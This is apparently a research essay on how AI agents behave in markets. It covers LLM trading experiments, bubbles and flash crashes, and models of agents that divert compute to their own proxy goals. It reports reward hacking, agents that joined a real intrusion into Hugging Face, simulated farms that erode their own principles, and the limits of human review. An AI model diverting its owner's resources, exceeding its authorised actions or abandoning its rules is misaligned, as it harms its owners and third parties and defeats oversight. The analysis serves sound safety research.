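When a language model trades, its reaction to a falling price or a worrying headline comes largely from its training, rather than from a written rule like those behind the failures of 1987 to 2012. Its prompt may set a goal, but researchers can only discover how it reacts by putting it in a market. Their results seem to conflict. In some experiments the models are steadier than finance professionals, and in others a few hundred of them crash a share's price within minutes.

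### Trusting private information

AI models behaved most steadily in the Federal Reserve experiment by Hansen and Lee, which repeated a 2009 study of 32 finance professionals in London. It tests for herding, which means following others instead of one's own information. A share is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Eight traders act in turn. Each receives a private hint that is right 70% of the time, sees what earlier traders did, and then buys, sells or does nothing. The price starts at 50 and moves after each trade. Meta's Llama 3, Amazon's Nova Pro and two versions of Anthropic's Claude took the traders' places.

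In the basic version, the price already reflects everything the earlier trades revealed, so a trader does best by following the hint. The models followed it in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%.

In another version, the dealer who sets the price thinks there is probably no news about the share, so he hardly moves the price after a trade. Traders can then profit by following others. After two purchases, the price has risen only to about 58, but a trader who knows there is news should value the share at about 69 even with a bad hint, because the two buyers probably had good ones. That trader should therefore buy. These opportunities arose in more than a third of the models' decisions, but the models never took one. They followed their hints 97% of the time, compared with 51% for the professionals.

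This was partly because the models did not use all the information they had. In nearly two thirds of their written explanations, the models valued the share using only their own hint, at 70 after a good one and 30 after a bad one. One agent with a bad hint bought at 15.5 because it valued the share at 30, although four of the six traders before it had sold.

Telling the models to act as professional traders maximising their firm's profit had little effect on their behaviour. They herded once the prompt spelled out when following the others was the best choice. In the version with the slow-moving price, they herded in 47% of decisions under this prompt, and their expected winnings roughly quadrupled. Hansen and Lee use the prompt to represent the tuning that a bank would give its own trading model. A real bank wouldn't know when the crowd was right, so its tuning would probably work less well,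 or teach the model to herd at the wrong times.

Some of the models' habits were unrelated to profit. When red marked the good hint and green marked the bad one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet traded the wrong way every time. The colors did not affect the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

A firm's own sales are the closest thing it has to a private hint. An agent that behaved like these models would cut investment when the firm lost customers, but might not treat other firms' cutbacks as a warning.

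### Forecasts that come true

The share in that experiment had a value that no trader could change. In many markets, what people expect also affects what happens. Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, compared two markets in which expectations push the price in opposite directions. Six agents forecast the next price in each of 50 rounds and earned more for accurate forecasts. Apart from small random changes, the price followed one of these formulas:

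speculative market: price = (20 ÷ 21) × (average forecast + 3)

producers' market: price = (20 ÷ 21) × (123 − average forecast)

In both markets, if everyone forecasts a price of 60, the price is 60. If everyone forecasts 80, the speculative price is about 79, which nearly confirms the mistaken forecast, because investors who expect a high price buy now and push it up. In the producers' market, the same forecast leads to a price of about 41, because farmers who expect a high price grow more and the extra supply lowers the price.

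GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reproduced the broad pattern seen in people if they could remember at least three rounds and their answers varied enough. The price swung around 60 and settled quickly in the producers' market, but approached 60 more slowly in the speculative market. The agents differed less from one another than human participants did.

Most later experiments used only speculative markets. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) used a type known for producing bubbles among people. A share pays an average of 0.7 per round, which is 5% of 14. Cash also earns 5%, and the experimenters buy back every share for 14 at the end, so a share is worth 14 throughout. The average price in 19 human markets typically differed from that value by about 21. With 20 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the typical difference was 0.7, and with GPT-3.5, the worst of six models, it was about 5.

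In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) ran nearly the same market with 14 models and found much larger differences between them. DeepSeek V3 priced the share almost exactly. Llama 3.1 70B typically missed by nearly 11, while its successor, Llama 3.3 70B, missed by about 0.2. A bank could therefore make a stable trading agent unstable, or the reverse, by updating its model.

Across the models, agents tended to expect recent price movements to continue. A 10% price rise in the latest round added about 1.2 percentage points to the return they forecast for the current round and 6 points to their forecast for the next ten. They also acted on their forecasts, whereas private investors often do little about theirs. During bubbles, agents often wrote in their plans that the share was overpriced but that they expected to sell it to someone else later.

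Ouyang and Sui made bubbles larger by telling agents to follow the trend, and smaller by telling them to focus on the share's value. They suggest that regulators could require the second kind of prompt. But every agent in their experiment received the same prompt. An agent that ignores a rising price may earn less than its rivals while the rise lasts, which would give its owner a reason to remove the prompt.

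In another experiment, models abandoned a sound valuation for this reason without anyone changing their prompts. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in a speculative market where the share was worth 60. When all six agents used the same model, five models produced bubbles, defined as at least three rounds in a row with the price above 300. Three, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, kept the price at or very near 60. The other seven avoided bubbles, but most of their agents made biased forecasts.

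Most of the models that produced bubbles had middling ability. Weak models didn't project trends forward aggressively enough to create a bubble, while the strongest calculated the share's value and stuck to it. Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, produced bubbles only with its reasoning mode on.

Saxena and colleagues then put six different models in one market. Only two of the models had produced bubbles when trading with copies of themselves, but the mixed market had a bubble in 26 of 50 runs, sometimes after 25 calm rounds, because the steady models changed their behaviour. When Gemini 3 Flash traded with five copies of Qwen3-14B, it first forecast 60, earned little, and soon started forecasting what the others would forecast. It eventually earned more than the Qwen copies, and the bubbles became shorter and sharper. GPT-5 Mini switched more cautiously, which slowed the bubbles, but it earned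 less.

The agents' earnings depended on predicting the price, so their objective rewarded following the crowd. Gemini also recognised parts of the experiment, which dates from 2008, and used a pricing formula that its prompt didn't contain. Saxena and colleagues tried only one mixture of six models, so their result shows that steady models can fail to calm a market but doesn't show how often they would.

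### Learning from losses

Many trading systems use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from its own gains and losses. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, compared Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, with language models. Their agents had money in an investment fund and chose whether to redeem their shares (take the money out) or stay. Redeeming paid a small but certain amount, while staying could pay more but paid nothing if the fund defaulted. A fund in middling condition could default just because too many investors redeemed.

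A Q-learning agent keeps an estimate of what each action pays. It usually chooses the action with the higher estimate and sometimes tries the other. After each result, it adjusts the estimate for the action it took:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (payment received − old estimate)

Suppose redeeming always pays 1, while staying pays 2 nine times out of ten and nothing otherwise. Staying is worth 1.8 on average, so the agent should stay. But if its learning rate is one half, a single default lowers its estimate for staying from 1.8 to 0.9, which makes redeeming look better. Once the agent redeems every time, it no longer sees the good results that would correct its estimate. With a lower learning rate, it would take several defaults close together to have the same effect.

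Psychologists and economists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid won't sit on a cold one either. In the experiment, all the Q-learning investors redeemed even when the fund was in good condition. *Ex Machina*, the full working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, adds that Q-learning investors coordinate well but the risk of default makes them redeem too much.

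The language models never redeemed when the fund was strong. They had trouble when its strength was intermediate. In that range, economic theory allows either everyone to stay or everyone to leave, because each investor does best by doing what it expects the others to do. Copies of the same model with the same instructions reached different conclusions about what the others would do, so some stayed and some left. Giving each copy its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund made the copies' beliefs and actions more alike. It had no effect on the Q-learning agents, which responded only to their past results.

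Hansen and Lee describe simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) in which trading programs that used reinforcement learning learned to collude, earning more than they would have by competing. The fund investors' coordination, by contrast, left all of them worse off. Whether reinforcement learning produces a cartel or a run on a fund seems to depend on which actions the market rewards while the agents are learning.

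### Similar models make similar mistakes

Like lenders that share a model, traders that use similar models may all make the same mistakes. When many agents act alike because they share models, data or objectives, their behaviour is correlated, and their mistakes do not cancel out in a large group. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) measured how much correlated behaviour to expect.

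They gave seven language models 64 trading situations that varied in the gap between the share's price and its value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. From each model's trades they removed the part that the gap explained, then checked whether what remained was similar across models. This remainder isn't always a mistake, since reacting to a trend or an analyst can be sensible. But the shared part doesn't shrink as more models join:

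variance of the average = (unshared part ÷ number of models) + shared part

For one model, the variance was about 0.021, of which 0.010 was shared. With eight models, it would fall only to about 0.011, compared with about 0.003 if the models were unrelated.

More capable models had more similar remainders. Scores on general ability explained roughly half of the variation in similarity between pairs, in analyses that also accounted for whether two models came from the same company. Coming from the same company made no significant difference. A regulator that encouraged banks to buy from different AI companies might therefore gain less variety than it hoped. But the evidence is weaker than the number of pairs suggests, because all 21 pairs came from only seven models, and one unusual model could affect six pairs.

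Ross and colleagues then tested similar behaviour in a simulated market. Language models traded a share alongside traders who bought and sold at random, while the share's value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. The higher the proportion of language models among the traders, the closer the price stayed to the value. When all the traders were language models, the average gap between price and value was between 1.3 and 2.1. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models tested, had the largest gap because it traded most cautiously.

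The benefit disappeared when every agent read the same misleading commentary. In each round, the agents read eight comments that claimed the value they had been shown was 25 to 30% too high and told them to trade on a lower one. An agent that accepted this when the value was 120 would conclude that the share was worth less than 100 and sell when it should have bought. With only language models trading, the gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as with only random traders.

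These comments contained an instruction as well as false information, so the result may partly reflect obedience. Lopez-Lira's optimistic traders also overrode an accurate estimate because of their assigned role. Each simulated market used only one language model at a time. Ross and colleagues show that capable models act more alike and that acting alike can be harmful, but they don't directly test whether a market with more capable models is riskier.

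### How many agents cause a crash

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) estimated how many similar agents it would take to crash a share's price. They first asked GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash what to do with 300 shares in various situations. In response to an unsourced headline about an accounting investigation, Luna sold in 77% of cases and the other two models sold in every case. When the models sold, they nearly always sold all their shares.

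Without a headline, the models reacted to prices quite differently from one another. Luna did nothing. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had dropped 6% in five minutes and its holding was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just acquired its shares.

The models were better at spotting a hoax that was in their training data. In 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report about President Obama. When Gemini was shown this report, it sold in 28% of cases, and most of its other answers identified the incident or called it a hoax. When "the President" replaced Obama's name, it sold in 96% of cases. Tests that replay famous events can therefore make a model look more cautious than it would be with new false reports.

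Wang and Saxena next simulated an hour of trading in a share worth $100. Some traders bought whenever the price was below this value and sold whenever it was above. Each AI agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, buying or selling as often as its model had in the earlier test. When the agents behaved like DeepSeek, the fake headline caused a crash, defined as a fall of at least 5%, in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 92% with 200, and 100% with 300.

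The 200 agents held 60,000 shares in total. The same market could absorb the sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes with a price fall of only 2.6%. The agents caused a larger fall with half as many shares because each sold its entire holding in a single order, and all the orders arrived within four minutes.

The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents. It covers the fake headline, a moderate sale by another investor, and a larger sale like the one in the 2010 Flash Crash.

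| Agents and controls | Fake headline | Moderate sale | Large sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange's pause for a single share | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Second source required for news | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Agents stop trading after a 3% loss | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Ten-minute freeze on agents' orders after a sharp fall | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

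The exchange pauses trading when a price stays 5% away from its average over the previous five minutes. This pause never took effect after the fake headline because the agents sold over several minutes, and the average fell along with the price. The freeze worked better because it reacted to an unusual fall within one minute, without waiting for a language model's output. However, the agents' own trades can set off the freeze in a calm market, which happened 0.6 times an hour with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with Gemini agents.

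The loss limit worked because it stopped an agent from trading. An ordinary stop-loss order, which sells a holding once it has lost 3%, turned 400 of 450 shocks into falls of more than half. Each round of sales pushed more agents past their own limits, much as portfolio insurance sales did in 1987.

Real agents don't all trade at the same time. When each agent traded at its own interval of between one and ten minutes, the headline caused a crash in only 13% of runs with 400 agents, but in 97% with 600. A crash also takes more agents in a larger market. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents were enough, about 1% of the agent-run accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026. But all 1,500 would have to hold the same share, use models that respond alike, and read the same news within minutes.

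### Why the experiments disagree

The models in the Federal Reserve experiment ignored the crowd, while those in the crash simulation sold together. Both results make sense if language models give more weight to what is in their prompts than to what other traders do. Agents would then act differently when given different private hints and alike when given the same headline. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on language models that trade, contrasts the Federal Reserve result with Fin-Bias, a study in which models copied analysts' ratings that appeared in their prompts. The greater weight given to prompts could also explain this conflict.

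The investors in the fund disagreed even though their prompts were identical, but those prompts gave them no reason to expect the others to stay or to leave. Agents with the same prompt seem to act alike when it clearly favours one decision, as a headline about an accounting investigation does. Real agents read many of the same headlines, so they will probably act most alike after dramatic news and vary more on ordinary days.

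Studies of bubbles differ in their results partly because they used different models and partly because the other traders in the market were different. A capable model that can calculate a share's value has good reason to trade on that value when everyone else does too, but it can earn more by following the trend when the other traders do. Testing each model by itself, or only with copies of itself, would miss this effect of the other traders.

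Q-learning agents differ from language models in a more basic way, because their behaviour depends on the losses they happened to incur during training. A firm could combine the two methods by training a language model further on trading results, but none of these experiments shows how such an agent would behave.

There is also little evidence from real markets. The same survey found no study that had applied the standard measures of herding to agents trading live, and it leaves open whether these agents mostly follow their own information or copy what they read.

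### Falling demand instead of falling prices

The agents in these experiments respond to prices, dividends, headlines or the condition of a fund. None of the experiments includes customers who stop buying, so the results apply to the demand brake only by analogy.

The producers' market run by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues is the closest to capital investment, because expecting high prices leads to more production, which lowers the price. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reduced their forecasts in response to the lower prices, as a balancing loop requires. But the instructions described the kind of market they were in, and a formula turned their forecasts into production. The models never had to decide whether to build a plant that would last ten years, or judge whether a fall in sales was temporary.

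Ross and colleagues lowered the share's value from 120 to 90 and kept it there, which resembles a lasting fall in demand. Agents with accurate information brought the price down towards the new value. The results with misleading commentary suggest that if many firms' agents bought the same sales forecast, and it wrongly described a slump as temporary, they could all keep investing at the same time.

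The crash simulation suggests that agents may also overreact to true news. When the share's true value fell by 8%, trading by 400 agents pushed the price 9.6 to 11.1% below the new value. The agents' owners ended up 4 to 6 percentage points worse off than if they had held their shares. With the freeze and the loss limit, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value. A purchasing agent that overreacted in the same way to one bad sales report might cancel far more orders than customers had cancelled.

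The fund experiment is relevant to the brake by constraint. If investors' agents had learned from past defaults to withdraw their money, a firm could lose its funding while its customers were still buying. Language models might leave the money in as long as the firm was clearly sound, but their response to a firm in middling health would be unpredictable.

Together, these results suggest that AI agents are at least as likely to overreact to bad news as not to react at all. In a boom, the tendency to extrapolate that Ouyang and Sui found would encourage firms to build too much. Both would make the economy's swings larger. However, an agent running a factory would see different information than a trader would, and would have more time to think.

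The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, has begun to build a test of AI investors with the Bank of England and the Bundesbank. *Project Logos* (BIS, 2026) will have language models manage portfolios in a simulated financial market and compare the models with asset managers that follow fixed rules. It will examine how the models interpret information, allocate capital and respond to limits over time, and what makes their decisions more or less alike.

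In *Why AI poses a threat to the financial markets*, an interview with Schreiber and Zydra, the Bundesbank's Köhler-Geib compared models trained on the same data to investors with exactly the same education. Project Logos could show whether such models choose the same investments, and under what conditions. It was still under way in June 2026, when BIS described its design but reported no results.

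## Whether market prices restrain an agent with its own goal

The models in the trading experiments mostly pursued the aims their prompts gave them. An agent can also acquire an aim during training that its owner doesn't share, such as passing tests without doing the work they are meant to measure, and use the owner's computing power to pursue it. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) asks whether market prices would restrain such an agent. Computing power spent on the agent's own aim earns the firm nothing. Pinter assumes the agent also cares about the firm's profit, so the lost income gives it a reason to limit how much computing power it diverts.

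### The agent's choice

The model contains many identical firms, each with an amount A of AI capacity. A firm's agent diverts an amount b to its own task and leaves A − b for useful work. The owner then hires people to work alongside the useful AI. The owner knows what the agent wants but can't control how it uses the capacity. Finally, a common loss, meaning one that hits all firms together, may destroy part of everyone's income. The agent chooses b to maximise

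m(X) × Π(A − b) + f(b)

Here Π is the firm's profit before any common loss, and f is the proxy score, the agent's reward from its own task, which is worth nothing to the owner. X is the total amount that all agents divert, and m(X) is the share of income that firms can expect to keep. With a 25% chance of losing 80% of income, for example, m is 0.8. Pinter gives the proxy score the form

f(b) = ψ log(1 + b/b₀)

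so each further unit of diversion adds less to the score. A higher ψ means that the agent cares more about its score, and a lower b₀ means that its interest fades sooner.

Diverting one more small unit raises the score by the slope of f, which is ψ ÷ (b₀ + b). It costs the firm Πₐ, the marginal profit from useful AI work, of which the firm expected to keep a share m. The agent diverts more as long as the gain exceeds the cost, so it stops where

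mΠₐ = ψ ÷ (b₀ + b), or b = ψ ÷ mΠₐ − b₀

With ψ = 10, b₀ = 1 and mΠₐ = 2, the agent diverts b = 10 ÷ 2 − 1 = 4. If the risk of a common loss cuts m by a fifth and Πₐ stays the same, mΠₐ falls to 1.6 and the agent diverts 5.25. If mΠₐ were 10 or more, the agent would divert nothing. An agent can therefore have a bad goal without acting on it, as long as useful work pays well enough.

### Why diversion can stay low or take over

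When all agents divert more, the amount of useful AI falls. Firms then want fewer workers, and wages fall until everyone has a job again. Useful AI becomes more profitable at the margin because it is scarcer and the people who work with it earn lower wages. Pinter calls this price discipline.

In his main example, if agents divert half of all capacity, output falls by 13% and Πₐ rises by 74%. But Πₐ would rise by 59% even if wages didn't change, because each firm gets diminishing returns from useful AI. So wages contribute only a small part of the restraint in this example.

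Common risk has the opposite effect. Pinter assumes that the more agents divert, the more likely a common loss becomes, because an agent's unauthorised actions can damage other firms. His example is the summer 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) reports that OpenAI was testing roughly 1,200 agents on a cybersecurity task and that about 700 of them took part in the intrusion. Damage can also spread by accident through systems that many firms share. Pinter cites a study that found network disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals right after a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike.

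As a common loss becomes more likely, firms expect to keep less of their profit, so useful work becomes less attractive to the agent. The proxy score is assumed to keep its full value, because a coding agent gets credit for passing a test today even if a disaster later wipes out the income from the software. If a common loss reduced the score as much as it reduced profit, the risk would no longer encourage diversion.

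Each agent's best choice therefore depends on how much it expects the others to divert. In Pinter's main example, three different expectations come true if all agents share them.

| Share of capacity diverted | Output before any loss (1 = no diversion) | Chance of a common loss | Expected share of income kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.99 | 14% | 86% |
| 35% | 0.92 | 83% | 18% |
| 87% | 0.66 | 99% | 2% |

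At 3% diversion, the firm can expect to keep most of its profit, and the agent has already gained the easiest part of its score. At 87%, the firm can expect to keep almost nothing, and diversion stops short of 100% only because the last bit of useful AI is so valuable. The middle outcome is unstable. Agents that expect 30% diversion choose less than 30%, and agents that expect 40% choose more than 40%, so repeated small errors lead away from it. People are better off with less diversion, but the model does not determine which outcome occurs.

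A small change in the agents' goals can also have a large effect. The table uses ψ = 0.023, but above about 0.027 only the high-diversion outcome remains. If each new version of a model put slightly more weight on test scores, its developer might see no change for several versions and then a sudden collapse.

These parameters are extreme, since a common loss in this example destroys 99% of output. The agents also have to know wages, profits and the probability of disaster. In the previous section's fund experiment, copies of one language model couldn't agree on what the others would do, so real agents might not settle on any of the three outcomes.

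### When firms build too much

Pinter next lets the owners choose how much AI capacity to install. Each owner correctly predicts how much its own agent will divert but ignores its effect on everyone else. When all firms expand, they bid up wages, which makes useful work less profitable and leads agents to divert more. The extra diversion makes a common loss more likely, which encourages still more diversion and directly threatens everyone's income.

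Pinter proves that people would be better off if all firms cut capacity slightly, provided that agents divert something and the risk feedback isn't strong enough to become a runaway loop. In his illustration, firms install 1 unit of capacity when the best amount is about 0.86. This over-investment happens in a healthy economy, with correct forecasts and owners who want only profit. A firm's NPV calculation would not show it, because the cost falls on other firms.

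With two sectors, the result can reverse. In Pinter's example, firms combine software and devices into a final product, and the software agents divert 61% of their capacity while the device agents divert 0.25%. More AI capacity in the device sector means more devices, which makes software relatively scarce and raises its price. Useful work then pays the software agents better, so they divert less. Each extra unit of capacity in devices lowers total diversion by about 0.02 units, while each extra unit in software raises it by 0.63. The market therefore builds too little capacity for devices and too much for software.

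In this example, a small tax on AI capacity would help if it applied to software or to both sectors, but it would do harm if it applied only to devices. Pinter tested 27 combinations of how strongly the agents valued their scores, and expanding the device sector made people better off in 25. But the effect depends on software and devices being hard to substitute for each other. If customers could easily replace one with the other, scarce software would not become expensive enough to change what its agents do. A government would need to know a lot about each industry to set such a tax correctly.

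### Checking agents, or putting them under one controller

Owners can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder to earn credit for software that doesn't work. In the model, this lowers ψ. If verification cut ψ from 10 to 5 in the worked example, b would fall from 4 to 1.5.

Pinter finds that firms may check their agents too much, even though one firm's checks also protect the others. When every firm checks its agents, useful production expands and wages rise, so useful work pays less than each owner expected and agents go back to diverting a little more. Whether the lower risk makes up for this depends on the numbers. The result is clearer if all firms keep the same budget but shift a little money from AI capacity to verification. Useful output then doesn't fall, the risk of a common loss decreases, and people are better off.

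A common controller, such as an AI provider that runs the agents of many firms, would consider two effects that an agent at one small firm ignores. First, diverting capacity lowers the wages its clients pay, which makes diversion cheaper. If wages take 40% of revenue and the controller runs half of all firms, this reduces its return on useful work by a fifth, so b in the worked example again rises from 4 to 5.25. Second, however, diversion endangers the profits of all its clients. Pinter shows that putting more firms under one controller can raise or lower diversion, depending on how sensitive the common risk is.

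### What the model proves about falling demand

Pinter shows that scarcity can restrain an agent that partly shares its owner's interests, but this is a different restraint from the demand brake. In his model, humans make the investment decisions, and agents only decide how to use the capacity their owners have already bought. Wages also adjust until everyone has a job, and people buy everything that firms produce, so a shortage of customers can't arise.

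His equations suggest that if it could, and wages stayed fixed, a lower price for the firm's product would make useful work less profitable and the agent would divert more. If prices fell by 10% in the worked example and labour costs were 40% of revenue, mΠₐ would drop from 2 to about 1.7, and b would rise from 4 to about 5 before anything else adjusted. Weak sales would reduce useful production, as they should, but the agent would use the spare capacity for its own task. An owner who judged by how busy the machines were might then conclude that the firm needed more of them.

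One extension, in which households save a fixed share of their income and invest it in AI capacity, comes closer to the brake by constraint. After a disaster destroys 20% of income, households can afford 20% less capacity the next year. Useful AI becomes scarcer, agents divert less, and the chance of another disaster falls from 4.9% to 3.0%. Both capacity and risk then recover as saving resumes. Lower income restrains investment here only because households can't borrow and all capacity wears out within a year.

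Pinter finds that automation weakens price discipline because wages matter less when people do less of the work, but also strengthens it because useful AI can do more and so becomes more valuable. In one example, when the share of tasks that need people falls from 65% to 55%, wages drop by 11%, output rises by 5%, and diversion falls from 11% to 7% of capacity. This example keeps the amount of AI fixed, but firms would probably respond by buying more.

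The model gives little idea of how large these effects are. Pinter had no data on diversion, so he asked four language models, three times each, to imagine 10,000 British software firms using the same coding agent for a year. Their central answers imply that agents would divert 1 to 7% of capacity, that a common loss would have a 0.1 to 1.3% probability, and that only one outcome is possible. But the low estimate of diversion is mostly an input, because he had asked the language models how much agents would divert if there were no common risk. The calculation adds at most 0.13 percentage points for that risk.

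The language models' answers differed on what counted as diversion. Some described cheating on tests within a firm, and others interference with shared systems. The models also generated 36 scenarios, one of which implies a 68% chance of a common loss and another an 83% chance. These answers help identify which assumptions would be dangerous, but they are not evidence about how real agents behave.

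### When competition selects the goals

Pinter's agents keep the same goals throughout. But if firms copy the agents that do best, competition may change which goals are common. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models machines that produce both consumer goods and new machines, and that install their own software on every machine they make. An efficient machine makes one replacement for itself and otherwise produces consumer goods. A faulty copy might make slightly more than one replacement.

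If buyers can see exactly what software a machine runs, faulty machines sell for less. Firms then have little reason to supply them with electricity, and they die out. But if buyers can only measure a machine's output with some error, small faults survive. Suppose the measurement can be off by up to 0.1, with errors becoming steadily rarer towards that limit. Buyers can then be sure a machine makes more than one copy only when they measure more than 1.1. They have a one in eight chance of catching a machine that makes 1.05 copies. If they destroy all its copies whenever they catch it, it leaves 1.05 × 0.875 = 0.92 copies on average and dies out. They have only a 1 in 200 chance of catching a machine that makes 1.01 copies, so it leaves about 1.005 on average and spreads.

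Once one such machine has taken over, a slightly worse one can spread in the same way. Ely and Szentes prove that with any measurement error, however small, the only stable outcome is an economy in which machines make only machines. This is von Neumann's economy without consumers, and it can arise even if nobody wants it.

The proof depends on people being unable to correct the software. *The Selfish Machine* objects that in practice people decide which AI systems to keep, and can select for obedience, much as breeders selected docile animals. Even a fiercely competitive market need not favour selfish systems if customers want obedient ones. But the paper accepts that systems which reproduced without human supervision would be dangerous. Its objection applies less to a purchasing agent if the owner selects only for last quarter's results and not for obedience.

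*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) gives a more hopeful account of competition between agents. If developers aim for the user's interests and miss in unrelated ways, many agents' errors roughly cancel out, and a user who can consult all of them may do nearly as well as with a perfect agent. But Ross and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar trading decisions even when different companies built them, so their errors might not cancel.

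In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) asks whether agents could police each other without any human control. Farms run by GPT-6 Luna grew barley or hops, traded to make beer, and then either gave the beer to people or used it to expand. The more a farm expanded, the more new farms inherited its written principles. Each farm also revised its principles every round.

| Starting principles | Share of beer given to people over 100 rounds |
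|---|---|
| Give away at least half | 14% |
| Also refuse to trade with farms that don't share | 22% |
| Also refuse farms that aren't selective about partners | 27% |

By the last 20 rounds, the share had fallen to about 6% in all three versions. The strictest farms also turned down so many trades that people received hardly more beer than under the second rule. Farms usually weakened their principles, made them conditional, or replaced them with notes about which seeds grew best, rather than dropping them outright. They preserved their principles better if they shared and enforced only when enough others did the same.

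Chassang replaced 40% of farms and rewrote a principle at a quarter of them each round to speed things up, so the results don't show how fast real agents would change. They do show how the brake by decision can disappear without anyone removing it. A rule such as "stop buying when sales fall" slows an agent's growth in every boom. If the agent revises its own instructions to improve its results, or its owner copies whichever agent grew fastest, that rule could be gone before the first slump.

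### Bankruptcy

Firms cannot fail in Pinter's model, because they have no debts and their profit before a common loss is always a positive share of output. The model therefore leaves out bankruptcy, which should counteract this selection by eventually closing any firm whose agent wastes enough money. *How to Count AIs* (2026) relies on a similar process for companies run by AI systems, arguing that selection takes over where incentives fail to align the agents' goals.

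Suppose we add debt to his main example, so that each firm owes 0.4 in interest. A firm earns a profit of 0.6 before interest if no agent diverts capacity. If only one firm's agent diverts 80% of capacity, wages don't change, that firm's profit falls to 0.35, and it fails. If every firm's agent diverts 80%, wages fall and each firm still earns 0.43, enough to survive. Bankruptcy therefore removes a single bad agent more reliably than a fault that all agents share, because the fall in wages that disciplines agents also keeps their firms solvent.

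Market prices also do not correct small faults. A firm whose agent diverts 3% of capacity loses about 1% of its profit, and it can bear that loss indefinitely. In Ely and Szentes's model, the faults that spread are the small ones.

Even a firm that is losing money can take years to fail. With constant losses, the time it has left is

years left = (cash + new funding) ÷ yearly loss

A firm with 100 in cash that loses 5 a year lasts 20 years. If the loss doubles every year, the firm runs out of cash during the fifth year, and another 100 from investors keeps it going only into the sixth. Outside funding therefore extends a firm's life much less when its losses are growing quickly than when they are steady. Zillow had enough cash and investments, ignoring its debts, to absorb another write-down like the one on its homes every quarter for more than two and a half years, and an agent with no instruction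 to stop might have used all of them. The largest technology companies also have profitable businesses that can cover an agent's losses indefinitely.

The prospect of a firm's failure restrains an agent only if the agent would lose something by it. An agent that earns its score today, as in Pinter's model, loses nothing if the firm is gone next year. The firm's owner could change that by making the reward depend on the firm's survival, but the agent might then hoard cash, as the treasury agents did. Closing the firm may not get rid of the agent either. Whoever buys the data centre may keep the software, and a competitor that takes over the customers may use an agent from the same provider. The failed firm's lenders and suppliers lose money. If many firms fail together, these losses are a common loss of the kind Pinter describes, and the surviving agents have less reason to do useful work.

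## Whether human approval still means anything at scale

If market prices and bankruptcy don't reliably stop an agent from investing too much, a person can still refuse to approve its plans. Requiring human approval before an agent's decisions take effect could preserve this check whatever the agent's objective. But it works only if the person is in a position to refuse, and that gets harder as agents make more decisions.

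### What an approver needs

Approval is meaningful if the approver has time to examine the decision, information that didn't come from the agent, the authority to refuse, and a record of sometimes refusing.

Independent information probably matters most for the demand brake. If an agent approves a project because it is still using last year's forecast, a human approver who reads only the agent's summary will agree, however long she spends on it. If she also has this quarter's sales figures, she can find the mistake and reject the project.

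The Financial Stability Board's June 2026 draft calls oversight meaningful when people have enough "ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". Incentive is useful to include. Zillow's managers had the authority to slow its home buying but, if the shareholders are right, a growth target gave them a reason not to.

A record of refusals is the easiest condition to check and to misread. Someone who has approved 10,000 decisions in a row may be supervising an excellent agent or may have stopped reading. Occasional refusals don't prove that a reviewer is reading, either. If 50 of 5,000 decisions are faulty, a reviewer who refuses 50 at random will catch an average of 0.5 faulty decisions. The June draft suggests investigating reviewers who approve everything, and those who override an agent so often that it must be badly aligned with what the firm wants. A firm could learn more by slipping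 in a few decisions it knows to be bad and counting how many its reviewers stop.

### How many reviewers it takes

Suppose a company's agents make 5,000 purchasing decisions a day and a careful review takes ten minutes. Reviewing them all would take 833 hours, or an eight-hour day for about 105 people. Five people would have 29 seconds per decision. That may be long enough to notice an extra zero, but not to find out whether customers still want the product.

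Careful review also has to be worth its cost. At 40 an hour, a ten-minute review costs 6.67. If 1% of decisions are faulty and reviewers catch every fault, review saves money only when the average fault would have cost more than 667. Reviewing orders this way would make sense for lorries but not for printer paper.

The firm could instead review a random sample. Five people spending ten minutes on each decision can review 240 a day. The table shows the chance that they recognise at least one fault in a day's sample.

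| Decisions reviewed | 1% faulty, reviewers recognise every fault | 1% faulty, reviewers recognise half | 0.1% faulty, reviewers recognise every fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 39% | 10% |
| 240 | 91% | 70% | 21% |

These percentages make sampling look better at stopping faults than it is. With 50 faulty decisions a day, the five reviewers would find an average of 2.4. If they glanced at all 5,000 decisions instead and recognised only one fault in ten, they would catch five. Sampling is more useful for discovering that the agent has a problem. Once the firm corrects the agent's instructions, the same fault should disappear from the next day's decisions, including those nobody reviews.

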